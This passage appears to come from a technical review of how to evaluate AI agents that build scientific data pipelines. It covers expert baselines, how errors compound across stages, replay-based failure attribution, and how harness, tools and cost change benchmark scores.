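Comparing outputs avoids the need to list valid pipelines, but it requires a program that finds and normalizes each kind of output, as at Livermore, and a trustworthy reference output. A faulty pipeline can also give the right output on one dataset by luck. The fruit-fly study reduced this risk by giving agents only a few recordings, typically 3 out of 44, and then running their code on the full set.

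Expert and model judges can also allow for valid alternatives. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instructs its judge to check whether a plan would work and to ignore whether it resembles the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's judgments matched those of human reviewers on about 50 of 54 plans that were valid but different from the reference.

Expert review should be blind, with the agent's and experts' pipelines mixed together and nothing to show who made each one. Even then, reviewers may disagree too much for their ratings to be useful. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated analyses by agents with and without extra written guidance. Experts' ratings of the same analysis differed, on average, by more than the ratings of the two groups did. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently reviewers tell good work from bad, was negative, so the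 ratings were no more consistent than chance. More reviewers, training and practice examples could help, but each would make the review more expensive.

### How good is the expert baseline?

What counts as "expert level" depends on which experts took part, how many there were, and what they had to work with. Evaluators often leave out these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks evaluators to state at least how much time the people had and what resources they could use. It also points out that people, like models, can score below their ability if they lack time, tools or a reason to try hard.

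METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) is a good example of a documented baseline. It reports more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience. In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so an evaluator who assumes that experts always succeed holds agents to a standard that experts don't meet. A reference pipeline has the same bias because it normally comes from a successful attempt.

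Experts also disagree with one another. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which many teams analyzed the same data. Twenty-nine teams disagreed about the size and significance of an effect in soccer data, and 73 teams testing a hypothesis about social policy disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In a new experiment, 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market and disagreed roughly as much as human teams had. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) shows how analysts can disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they can reasonably choose different regression methods and control variables.

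An agent's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts agree with each other. Suppose five experts each build a pipeline for the same task, and the average stage F1 between any two of them is 0.80. An agent that averages 0.78 against the five is almost as close to them as they are to each other, although 0.78 on its own looks like a clear shortfall. If the evaluator instead scores each pipeline against its closest reference, each expert's pipeline is compared with only four others, so the agent's should also be compared with four at a time.

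### Brieflow-auto

An agent can follow an expert's pipeline exactly and still get a different result by choosing different settings. Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*. In an optical pooled screen, biologists alter genes in a large population of cells, photograph the cells, and read a genetic barcode inside each cell to identify the altered gene. An established pipeline called Brieflow matches the images to the barcodes, and a harness called Brieflow-auto lets Claude Code operate the pipeline.

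The researcher describes the experiment and approves the launch. The agent then tunes the settings within fixed ranges, runs the pipeline's seven modules and recovers from known failures. It is not allowed to change the pipeline's code or its quality thresholds. Each screen has 212 settings and other variables. In the two cases with surviving records, the agent asked the researcher 6 questions in one and 9 in the other.

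The team reanalyzed five screens that researchers had analyzed by hand. A cell is usable if the pipeline can confidently match it to a single gene.

| Screen | Usable cells, by hand | Usable cells, agent | Change | Usable share, by hand | Usable share, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denali | 11.08 million | 11.51 million | +3.8% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Jebel | 1.43 million | 1.49 million | +4.4% | 52.8% | 51.3% |
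| Kilimanjaro | 2.22 million | 2.74 million | +23.4% | 48.1% | 59.2% |
| Mayon | 2.19 million | 3.04 million | +39.2% | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| Shasta | 6.76 million | 8.16 million | +20.6% | 49.2% | 59.1% |

The number of usable cells rose every time, probably largely because of more careful tuning. On one screen, for example, the researchers had set the nucleus diameter to a round figure of 15 pixels, and the agent used a measured value of 13.97.

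But more usable cells are an improvement only if the matches are correct, and Di Bernardo and colleagues say they measured yield, not accuracy. If looser settings produced 20% more matches and half of the extra ones were wrong, those errors would make up about 8% of the total (10 out of 120). A larger share of barcode reads matched the list of known barcodes, which is reassuring, but both analyses had recorded this share for only two of the five screens.

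The comparison differs from a controlled one in other ways. The hand analyses were past work, with no matched limit on time or effort, and a researcher who tried as many settings as the agent might have done equally well. The team had also improved the pipeline's file formats and notebooks, although the code for reading barcodes stayed the same. The developers had built their experience of what goes wrong into the harness, so the result reflects their expertise as well as the agent's. A fair test would compare experienced analysts and the agent on equal terms, including the same version of the pipeline, and have someone check a sample of the matches without knowing who produced them.

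### Competing with human teams

Competitions score only the output, so an agent can be compared with human competitors without a reference pipeline. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) turns ten medical-imaging competitions into 20 tasks, such as outlining stroke damage on brain scans and finding diseased teeth on X-rays. An agent has 24 hours to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions.

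They rank each agent against the top ten human entries, or fewer if the leaderboard is shorter. With *n* human entries, the agent's percentile is

1 − (rank − 1)/*n*

so first place gives 100% and eleventh place, behind all ten, gives 0%. An agent at 0% could therefore still have beaten most of the people who entered. The rank is an average over several measures, which can also produce odd results. In a task on classifying brain arteries, one agent reached the 50th percentile with an accuracy of 0.28, while another reached only the 33rd with 0.33. The human reference was 0.73.

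A different weakness of percentiles on full leaderboards is that they can exaggerate small differences in score. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a text-processing competition with closely bunched scores, where an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. It is best to report the raw score beside the percentile.

The three agents that Kenia and colleagues tested, using GPT-5, averaged between the 5th and 12th percentiles. Those results are out of date, but a side experiment still shows that knowing the expert's pipeline was not enough to build it. On ten earlier medical tasks, the researchers gave the agents the winning team's description of its method. One agent, AIDE, scored better with the description on four tasks and worse on five, and failed the remaining one with and without it.

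Newer agents do much better. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, tested a system called AMID, using GPT-5.5, on the same 20 tasks. It produced a valid submission for every task and reached or passed the human reference on four. These five tasks show the range (higher is better):

| Task | Best of the three earlier agents | AMID | Human reference |
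|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diseased teeth | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Outlining cells | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Outlining stroke damage | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Classifying brain arteries (CT) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Improving ultrasound images | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The human scores come from the competitions' original test sets, which are not public, so ReX-MLE held out part of the public training data as its own test set. The agents therefore faced different test images and had less data to learn from. Liu and colleagues treat the human scores as an approximate guide for this reason. A lead of 0.90 to 0.88 is weak evidence of better performance, but the differences in data can't easily explain a gap of 0.19 to 0.91.

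*HealthAgentBench* (2026) compares newer agents with pipelines built by human engineers. All six agents met the required standard on at least seven of the 11 tasks that involved predicting patients' outcomes from their records, and GPT-6 Astra met it on all 11. The agents' results on medical images still varied sharply from task to task.

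## How do errors at one stage affect the final result?

An agent can be good at every stage of a pipeline and still often get the final result wrong. Suppose it has a 95% chance of doing each of the five variant-calling stages correctly, an error at any stage spoils the list of variants, and errors at different stages are unrelated. The probability that all five stages are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

With 20 stages, it would be only 36%.

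An agent that repairs its errors does much better. If it notices and fixes 80% of them, the error rate at each stage falls from 5% to 1%, and the five-stage pipeline succeeds 0.99⁵, or 95%, of the time. For *n* stages with an error rate *e*, of which the agent repairs a share *r*,

success rate = (1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent can notice many more errors than it repairs. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) describes a pipeline of language-model steps that received deliberately degraded evidence. In 71 of 240 sequences, the pipeline detected the problem but did not recover, and only 17 sequences succeeded.

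### Why stages are not independent

If each of five stages succeeds in 95% of runs, the overall success rate can be between 75% and 95%. It is 75% if no run contains more than one error, and 95% if the same 5% of runs fail at every stage. A messy dataset tends to cause errors at several stages of the same run, which moves the rate toward 95%.

Early errors also cause later ones. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, measured this with 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long. Seven models worked through the bugs in order. In one test, the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs were already in place. In another, the agent had to build on its own earlier fixes. The average success rate per bug was 58.9% in the first test and 36.5% in the second. GPT-5.5's results show where the difference arose:

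| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs when it started from correct code, so those bugs were not inherently harder. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a particular file, the earlier fix had usually left out something that the later fix needed. These omissions were about nine times as common as excessive changes.

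Multiplying the three rates in the bottom row predicts that GPT-5.5 would fix 7% of whole chains, but it fixed about 23%. The product is too low because the scores for the second and third bugs already include the effect of earlier errors, so multiplying counts that effect again.

The remedy is to score each stage only on the runs in which all the earlier stages were right:

P(all right) = P(1st right) × P(2nd right, if the 1st is) × P(3rd right, if the first two are) × …

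This formula holds whether or not the stages are independent. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent aligns the reads correctly 80 times. It then calls the variants correctly in 72 of those 80 runs and in none of the other 20. The plain score for calling is 72%, which makes calling look like the weaker stage, and multiplying the two plain scores gives 58%. The conditional score for calling is 72/80, or 90%, which is higher than the 80% for alignment, so alignment is the stage to improve. Multiplying 80% by 90% gives the true success rate of 72%.

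Conditional scores can still be misleading, because the runs that pass the early stages may be the ones with easier data. Starting every run from the expert's intermediate output avoids this. The product of the stage scores is also lower than the actual success rate if a later stage can correct an earlier error, because some runs then succeed despite a failed stage.

Whether a later stage can correct an earlier error depends partly on what information it receives. For example, an agent can redo a bad alignment only if it still has the original reads, not just the list of variants. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tested four small models on math problems, in pipelines where each stage received only the output of the one before. A single fault at the first stage cut accuracy to between 23% and 67% of its normal level.

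### Errors that stop, errors that pass and errors that don't matter

Some errors stop the pipeline, which at least makes them easy to notice. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) describes an agent that couldn't find a data column because the column's name contained an extra space. The agent tried another approach, which also failed, and kept failing until it reached its limit on attempts. The agents in that study used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models.

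Other errors go undetected and the result still looks plausible. In a travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged, so the final plan was still wrong.

Some differences that look like errors have no effect. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) had an agent measure gene activity from the same simulated data four times. The agent ran the right program, Salmon, but used three different combinations of options across the four runs. The counts from the runs had a correlation of 1.000, so a checker that required identical settings would have rejected good results.

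Repair changes which kinds of errors remain. In the five-stage example, suppose the agent repairs the 80% of errors that produce an error message. The success rate rises from 77% to 95%, but every remaining failure is silent, meaning it produces no error message. Users of such an agent see almost no failures, so they have little reason to check for the wrong results that remain. Most failed ThinkingBox runs were already silent.

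### BioAgent Bench

The ten tasks in BioAgent Bench cover common kinds of bioinformatics work, including finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family, calling variants in a well-studied human sample, and identifying viruses in a dolphin's feces. Every task has to run in under four hours with 48 GB of memory, which excludes many realistic datasets. Only four tasks have answers that a checker can mark simply as right or wrong.

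Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. These figures don't measure how many analyses were correct, because the grader, GPT-5.1, was told to prioritize completion over correctness. Yang and colleagues found that completion and correctness can differ widely on these tasks.

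To find out whether an agent checks its inputs, Fa and colleagues altered each task in three ways and ran it again with GPT-5.2:

| Alteration | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | About 90% of the letters in the reads become N, for "unknown" | The agent noticed in 7 of 10 tasks |
| Decoy file | An unrelated bacterium's genome sits among the genomes to compare | The agent used the decoy in 2 of 10 tasks |
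| Longer prompt | 800 to 1,900 words of related but unnecessary background | Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average |

The agent noticed corrupted inputs in seven tasks, but the corruption in those was obvious. In six of them the reads were almost entirely Ns, and in the seventh every measurement was 777. The three corruptions it missed left files that programs could process without errors: a results table with uninformative values, genomes with 1,600 extra letters in random places, and scrambled information about the family with cystic fibrosis. In the last case, the agent continued and gave a wrong answer.

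The agent didn't always stop when it noticed the damage. In three tasks it reported the problem and then tried to work around it, typically by using a different analysis or a downloaded reference. The user may learn very little about the original sample from a result obtained that way.

The agent misused the decoys because it chose inputs by their file names or because they were available. In one task it collected every file with the right ending, so it included *E. coli* in a comparison of four *Micrococcus* genomes. In the other it used a database of viruses to classify bacteria.

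These results are rough because each altered task ran only once. With the longer prompt, completion fell by 100 points on three tasks but rose by 75 points on another, and it is hard to see why irrelevant text would help.

Results also varied a lot even when nothing was altered. Fa and colleagues ran nine of the tasks four times each and measured the overlap between the results, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items. The average overlap was 0.48. They report 0.43, apparently because they divided by ten tasks instead of nine. On a task about mutations in *E. coli* the overlap was zero, although the runs could have found the same mutations and numbered their positions differently.

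### A clinical analysis with a published answer

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through five stages of a clinical study: choosing a research question, planning the statistics, preparing the data, running the analysis and writing it up. Their benchmark was a published study of 7,802 eyes with neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The published study's data and a validated script that reproduces its results are both public.

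The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used in three modes. In Chat it only converses, in Code it writes programs and runs them on the user's computer, and in Cowork it works most independently and can choose its own programming language. The agent was run nine times in each mode, for a total of 27 runs. In three of the nine it proposed research questions, in three it wrote and carried out its own statistical plan, and in three it carried out the researchers' plan.

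The agent's research questions were important, if not very original, and it chose the right statistical methods in all nine plans. Most of the serious errors arose when the agent turned a plan into code, and good plans did not prevent them. The two best plans led to the worst analyses, while the least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of patients. Fa and colleagues found that models with better plans tended to complete more of the pipeline (a correlation of 0.61). Plan quality may therefore help to distinguish strong models from weak ones without showing whether a particular run is correct.

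These were the main errors:

| Error | Effect | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A strict inequality, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", in the selection rule | 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 | Reading the selection code |
| Including the number of injections in a formula that should leave it out | An estimate 12–15% too low in some runs | Comparing the formula with the plan |
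| Splitting patients' histories into too many intervals | Apparent predictive accuracy of 0.867 instead of 0.749 | Counting the rows of data (83,088 instead of 35,949) |
| Reversing the direction of an effect | A report that better initial vision went with losing good vision sooner | Knowing what is medically plausible |

A non-expert would notice a crash, which happened in one run, but could easily miss all the errors in the table. The inflated accuracy is especially deceptive because it makes the analysis look better. Comparing the written report with the program's output wouldn't help much, because the agent nearly always copied the numbers correctly. In the run that reversed an effect, the agent called the result a paradox and reported it with confidence.

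Repeating the analysis may not expose an error. In all six Chat and Code runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it made the same selection error and arrived at 5,794 eyes. With the researchers' more detailed plan, the agent selected the right number of eyes in seven of the eight completed runs. But in all eight it included the number of injections in the formula, even though the researchers had told it in the plan to leave this out and explained why.

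Some of these errors barely affected the main findings. The median time for patients to reach good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years whether runs used 5,794 eyes or 5,978. The hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster patients with better initial vision reached that level, also hardly changed. Several runs with the smaller group reported 1.075 per letter on the eye chart, which is equivalent to 1.436 (1.075⁵) per five letters, compared with the published 1.434. Including the number of injections was harmless in four of the eight runs but made the hazard ratio clearly too low in the other four.

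The published analysis had flaws too. It treated two eyes of the same patient as unrelated, and it assumed that each variable's effect stays constant over time, which did not hold for several variables. In the original runs, the agent reproduced this model and never tested the assumption. When Wu and colleagues later told it to test the assumption, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. A checker that only compared results with the published ones would have missed the problem.

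### Finding the first faulty step

A wrong result may stem from an error made much earlier in the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs of coding agents that used 2025 models. In half the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by about step 12. It took until about step 16 for half the runs to show any visible sign of failure.

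LongRCA Bench tests how well language models can find the faulty step in a failed run by reading its record. It contains 1,140 runs, which average 156 steps. People marked the step that introduced the decisive error in each run, and a median of 48 more steps followed it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the records, five existing methods found the exact step in 3% to 13% of runs, and a new method by Zhang and colleagues found it in 24.1%. The new method retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. On a sample of 200 runs, its success rate with the best of five models was 31.5%.

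The task is hard for people too. Two annotators marking the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, so some of the models' "wrong" answers may be reasonable. In other benchmarks, high scores can be almost meaningless. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases.

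Reading also has a more basic limit. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, it can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. To do that, somebody has to change the suspected step and see what happens.

An evaluator can often find the first error that matters in a software pipeline by substitution, without running the agent again. The evaluator runs the expert's remaining stages on the agent's aligned reads. If the resulting list of variants is right, the alignment was good enough, and the evaluator repeats the test with the agent's sorted reads, and so on. The first stage whose output leads to a wrong list contains the error. This method ignores harmless differences, but it works only if the expert's programs can read the agent's files.

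Jin and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier fixes with correct ones and let it try the later bug again. The agent then fixed 318 of the 663 later bugs it had originally failed to fix (48%), so earlier errors seem to have caused about half of those failures. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

Replay can correct for luck. *DoVer* (2025) treats a suspected step as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control:

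1. Restore everything to its state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one, and let the same agent finish the task. Do this five times.
3. Do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate.

One study asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs of office tasks. A control was necessary because restarting from a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time. Corrections by the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over this control, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was at fault, but came eighth in repairing the runs. A successful repair doesn't prove that the corrected step was the first faulty one, because a later action can undo an earlier error.

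Replay depends on restoring the state completely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with tools that failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Saved states that appeared identical to the original led to different continuations in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved this position too, every continuation matched.

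Some failures can't be traced to a faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer-service runs. For only 66 of them, they could confirm by replay that an action had made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the task. To diagnose such a run, an evaluator needs to know which stages are missing, and can find out by comparing the run with the reference pipeline.

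## What besides the model changes the score?

GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its runs on a set of everyday tasks in the Pi harness and 55.4% of its runs on the same tasks in Claude Code. Each score applies only to a particular combination of model, harness, components, budget and tasks, and changing any of these may change the score.

### The same model in different harnesses

Those two figures come from ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation built with several partners. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced it in November with results for 12 models in five harnesses. The 53,100 runs covered 100 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 62.5% across the harnesses. The tasks are errands, such as choosing a restaurant or checking receipts against a spreadsheet, rather than data pipelines. But the agent has to find its evidence among a median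 of 188 files, some of them out of date, and on most tasks a run passes only if it meets every criterion.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, extended the test to 19 models and 84,600 runs. The five best models had these success rates:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% |
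| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scores 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code. Models don't always score best in their own developer's harness. Fable scored higher in Hermes than in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher in Pi than in OpenAI's Codex.

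Across all the models, the choice of model affects the score far more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart, while one model's best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, the gap between models fell to 7.9 points, while the gap between harnesses hardly changed, at 9.6 points. Koc and colleagues warn against reading this as a rule about strong models, because picking the five highest scores selects models that are close together. Still, most people who choose an agent are choosing among the leading models, and for them the harness matters about as much as the model.

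*How good is your harness?* similarly found that picking the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained about as much as picking the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness often matters more than the model when the models have similar ability. Neither claim extends to weak models. GPT-6 Luna passed between 15% and 21% of its ShellBench runs, whichever harness it used.

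Readers can't separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's if a leaderboard runs each model in only one harness. In the first Terminal-Bench 3.0 results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Codex and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% in Claude Code. Swapping the harnesses might reverse that order. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports scores for combinations of model and agent software.

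### Three times the cost, fewer correct results

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compared seven harnesses on 300 tasks that resemble pipeline work more closely, such as cleaning sales data and repairing code. Ten models attempted the 274 tasks that involve only text and data, once in each harness. Scripts checked the final files and gave partial credit for each finished part, but a run that broke a safety rule scored zero. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

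| Harness | Mean score (of 100) | Fully correct | Cost per task | Cost per fully correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 71.5 | 29.2% | $0.27 | $0.94 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 27.0% | $0.30 | $1.10 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 31.0% | $0.32 | $1.03 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 32.1% | $0.32 | $1.00 |
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 23.0% | $0.35 | $1.51 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 24.8% | $0.38 | $1.54 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 24.8% | $0.95 | $3.82 |

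Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw and produced 68 fully correct results, compared with OpenClaw's 85. With one run per task, some of the difference may be luck, but there is no sign that spending more improved the results.

Most of the money went on repeated calls to the model. Nanobot made about 38 requests per task, while the other harnesses made 9 to 15. Yao and colleagues found one likely cause of Nanobot's extra requests in runs with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Harnesses shorten a long conversation to keep it within the model's limit, and in 38 of the 237 runs they inspected, Nanobot had replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model saw it. In one of these runs, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its own code until the 46th request.

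The gaps were larger with some other models. GLM-5.3, for example, got 35.8% of tasks fully correct in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex. No harness was best for all ten models. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model using some tasks and measured the results on others. This raised the share of fully correct results by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one harness for every model. A laboratory that tries seven harnesses and keeps the best one should therefore measure it again on new tasks.

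### The components on offer

The harness also determines which tools the agent can call and what they are named. Qwen3.8-27B had a mean score of 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose. OpenCode has a tool for reading files. Goose doesn't, so the model has to read text files through the command line. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose lacks, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". Other models switched to the command line. Qwen's calls to missing tools occurred on only 33 of 261 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. On other tasks in Goose, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the plan down or carried it out.

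The number of components also affects the score. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* found that agents choose less accurately from a larger catalog. Documentation matters too. In *Build-Bench*, Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) had agents compile open-source programs, which means turning the source code into software that runs. The same agent, using the 2025 model o3-mini throughout, succeeded on 48.0% of projects when it started from the project's introductory page alone, 63.1% when a language model first searched for build instructions, and 68.2% when the researchers supplied the right instructions.

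For a variant-calling test, the evaluator should publish the whole catalog, including each program's name, description and version. An agent with a ready-made "align reads" component has an easier task than one that has to work out the aligner's options from its manual.

### When success, elapsed time and processor time disagree

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two agent frameworks on getting someone else's software to run, a step that comes before most pipelines. Each of its 334 tasks supplies a project, a description of a bug and the correct fix. The agent must build a working environment and write a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

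SWE-Builder divides the work among four agents, calls them again when a test fails, and reuses environments that worked for similar versions of the same project. RepoLaunch uses one agent that types commands in sequence. The table averages the results of ten models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| | SWE-Builder | RepoLaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.6% | 8.9% |
| Elapsed time | 34 hours | 9 hours |
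| Processor time | 620 seconds | 6,250 seconds |

SWE-Builder had a higher success rate than RepoLaunch and used less processor time, but RepoLaunch finished sooner. The framework mattered more than the model here, since the weakest model in SWE-Builder had a higher success rate (17.2%) than the strongest model in RepoLaunch (11.7%).

If the elapsed times cover the whole set of tasks, SWE-Builder took about 20 minutes per working environment and RepoLaunch about 18, so RepoLaunch's speed comes almost entirely from failing sooner. Comparing the times also requires some care because SWE-Builder handled 5, 8 or 12 tasks at once, depending on the round, while RepoLaunch always handled 8.

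The tenfold difference in processor time is mostly due to one model. Claude Sonnet 4 used 49,560 seconds in RepoLaunch, where the median model used about 1,500. The median in SWE-Builder was about 650. Ten minutes of processor time seems too little for 34 hours of building software, so the measurement may not include work done inside the containers.

SWE-Builder reuses environments, which helps on this benchmark because up to eight tasks come from each project. A laboratory that needs one environment for each of many projects would benefit less.

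### Comparing agents at equal cost

Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of tasks at $1 per run, and another succeeds on 40% at $0.20. The cheaper agent can make five attempts for $1. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success on every task, and a perfect check picks out a good result, the five attempts produce a success 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If the agent always solves the same 40% of tasks, the extra attempts add nothing. The evaluator has to run both agents on the same budget to find out which case is closer to reality.

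Extra attempts can also make an agent's design look better than it is. The Build-Bench agent, using GPT-4o, compiled 54.7% of projects in one attempt and 65.5% in the best of three. Comparing its best-of-three score with another agent's single-attempt score would credit its design with about 11 points that came from the extra attempts.

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that evaluators should report accuracy and cost together. They showed that, on a set of short programming exercises, calling the model again whenever its code failed the example tests could match much more complex and expensive agents.

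*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, the paper plots the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents that no other agent beats on accuracy or cost without doing worse on the other. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much, so GPT-5 is not on the frontier.

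Later studies show that agents with similar success rates can differ widely in token use and cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of its runs at $0.19 per run, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10. With only 100 tasks, the 1.1-point difference is too small to show that Astra is better.

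The frontier also depends on what counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Luna in Harness-Bench, three harnesses are on the frontier by mean score. When only fully correct results count, OpenClaw is the only harness on the frontier because it is both the cheapest and the best.

Many models have an effort setting, also part of the budget, that controls how much they reason before acting. In ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, so it ranked fourth when Koc and colleagues averaged scores across settings and first when every model used its highest setting.

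More reasoning doesn't always help. With older models, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. The exception in ShellBench, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell by an average of 4.1 points, but most of that came from one harness, Pi, where it fell from 61.3% to 46.0%. Without Pi, the average drop is only 1.3 points. Something may have broken in Gemini 4 Carbon's runs with Pi, or in the connection between the two.

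An equal-cost comparison should count everything the agent spends, including failed attempts and calls to helper models. Evaluators should publish token counts as well as dollars, because prices change and evaluators sometimes have to guess them. Koc and colleagues, for instance, had to price one of Meta's models at another model's rates.

### Which tasks, and who chose them

CompileAgent's success rate at compiling software varied with the choice of test projects. It succeeded on 89% of 100 well-known projects, which averaged more than 8,000 "stars" (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub). For Build-Bench, Zhang and colleagues later drew 385 projects at random from those that passed basic filters, such as having at least 50 stars. CompileAgent succeeded on about 50% of these.

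Even that figure applies only to projects that an expert could build. The researchers tried all 385 by hand and kept the 148 they could compile. The rest included programs for other operating systems and projects with missing files, so leaving them out was reasonable. But CompileAgent's successes are only about 19% of the original sample, and an agent earns no credit on the benchmark for recognizing that a project can't be built.

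Choosing tasks only for their low success rates creates a different problem, because it selects broken tasks first. The Terminal-Bench team searched more than 30 benchmarks for difficult tasks and rejected about a third of the hardest candidates because they were broken (*Harbor Index*). In one, the software never triggered the events that the agent was supposed to respond to, so every run timed out.

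Using a model to select tasks or grade runs may also affect that model's score. ShellBench's reviewers judged the difficulty and fairness of each task partly from trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. If they tended to reject tasks that these two models solved easily, both models' scores would be too low relative to other models' scores. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded most of the final runs, including its own, which could raise its score.

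The safest method is to define the kind of work the agent will do, sample from it at random, and report every exclusion. A genomics laboratory could draw 50 analyses at random from last year's requests instead of choosing 50 good examples.

### Did the agent build the pipeline or remember it?

Popular projects are easier partly because they have better documentation. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that models have memorized how to build some of them. The same could happen with any public reference pipeline. For example, many tutorials cover the five stages of variant calling, and a model trained on those tutorials can reproduce the commands without working them out from the data or the catalog.

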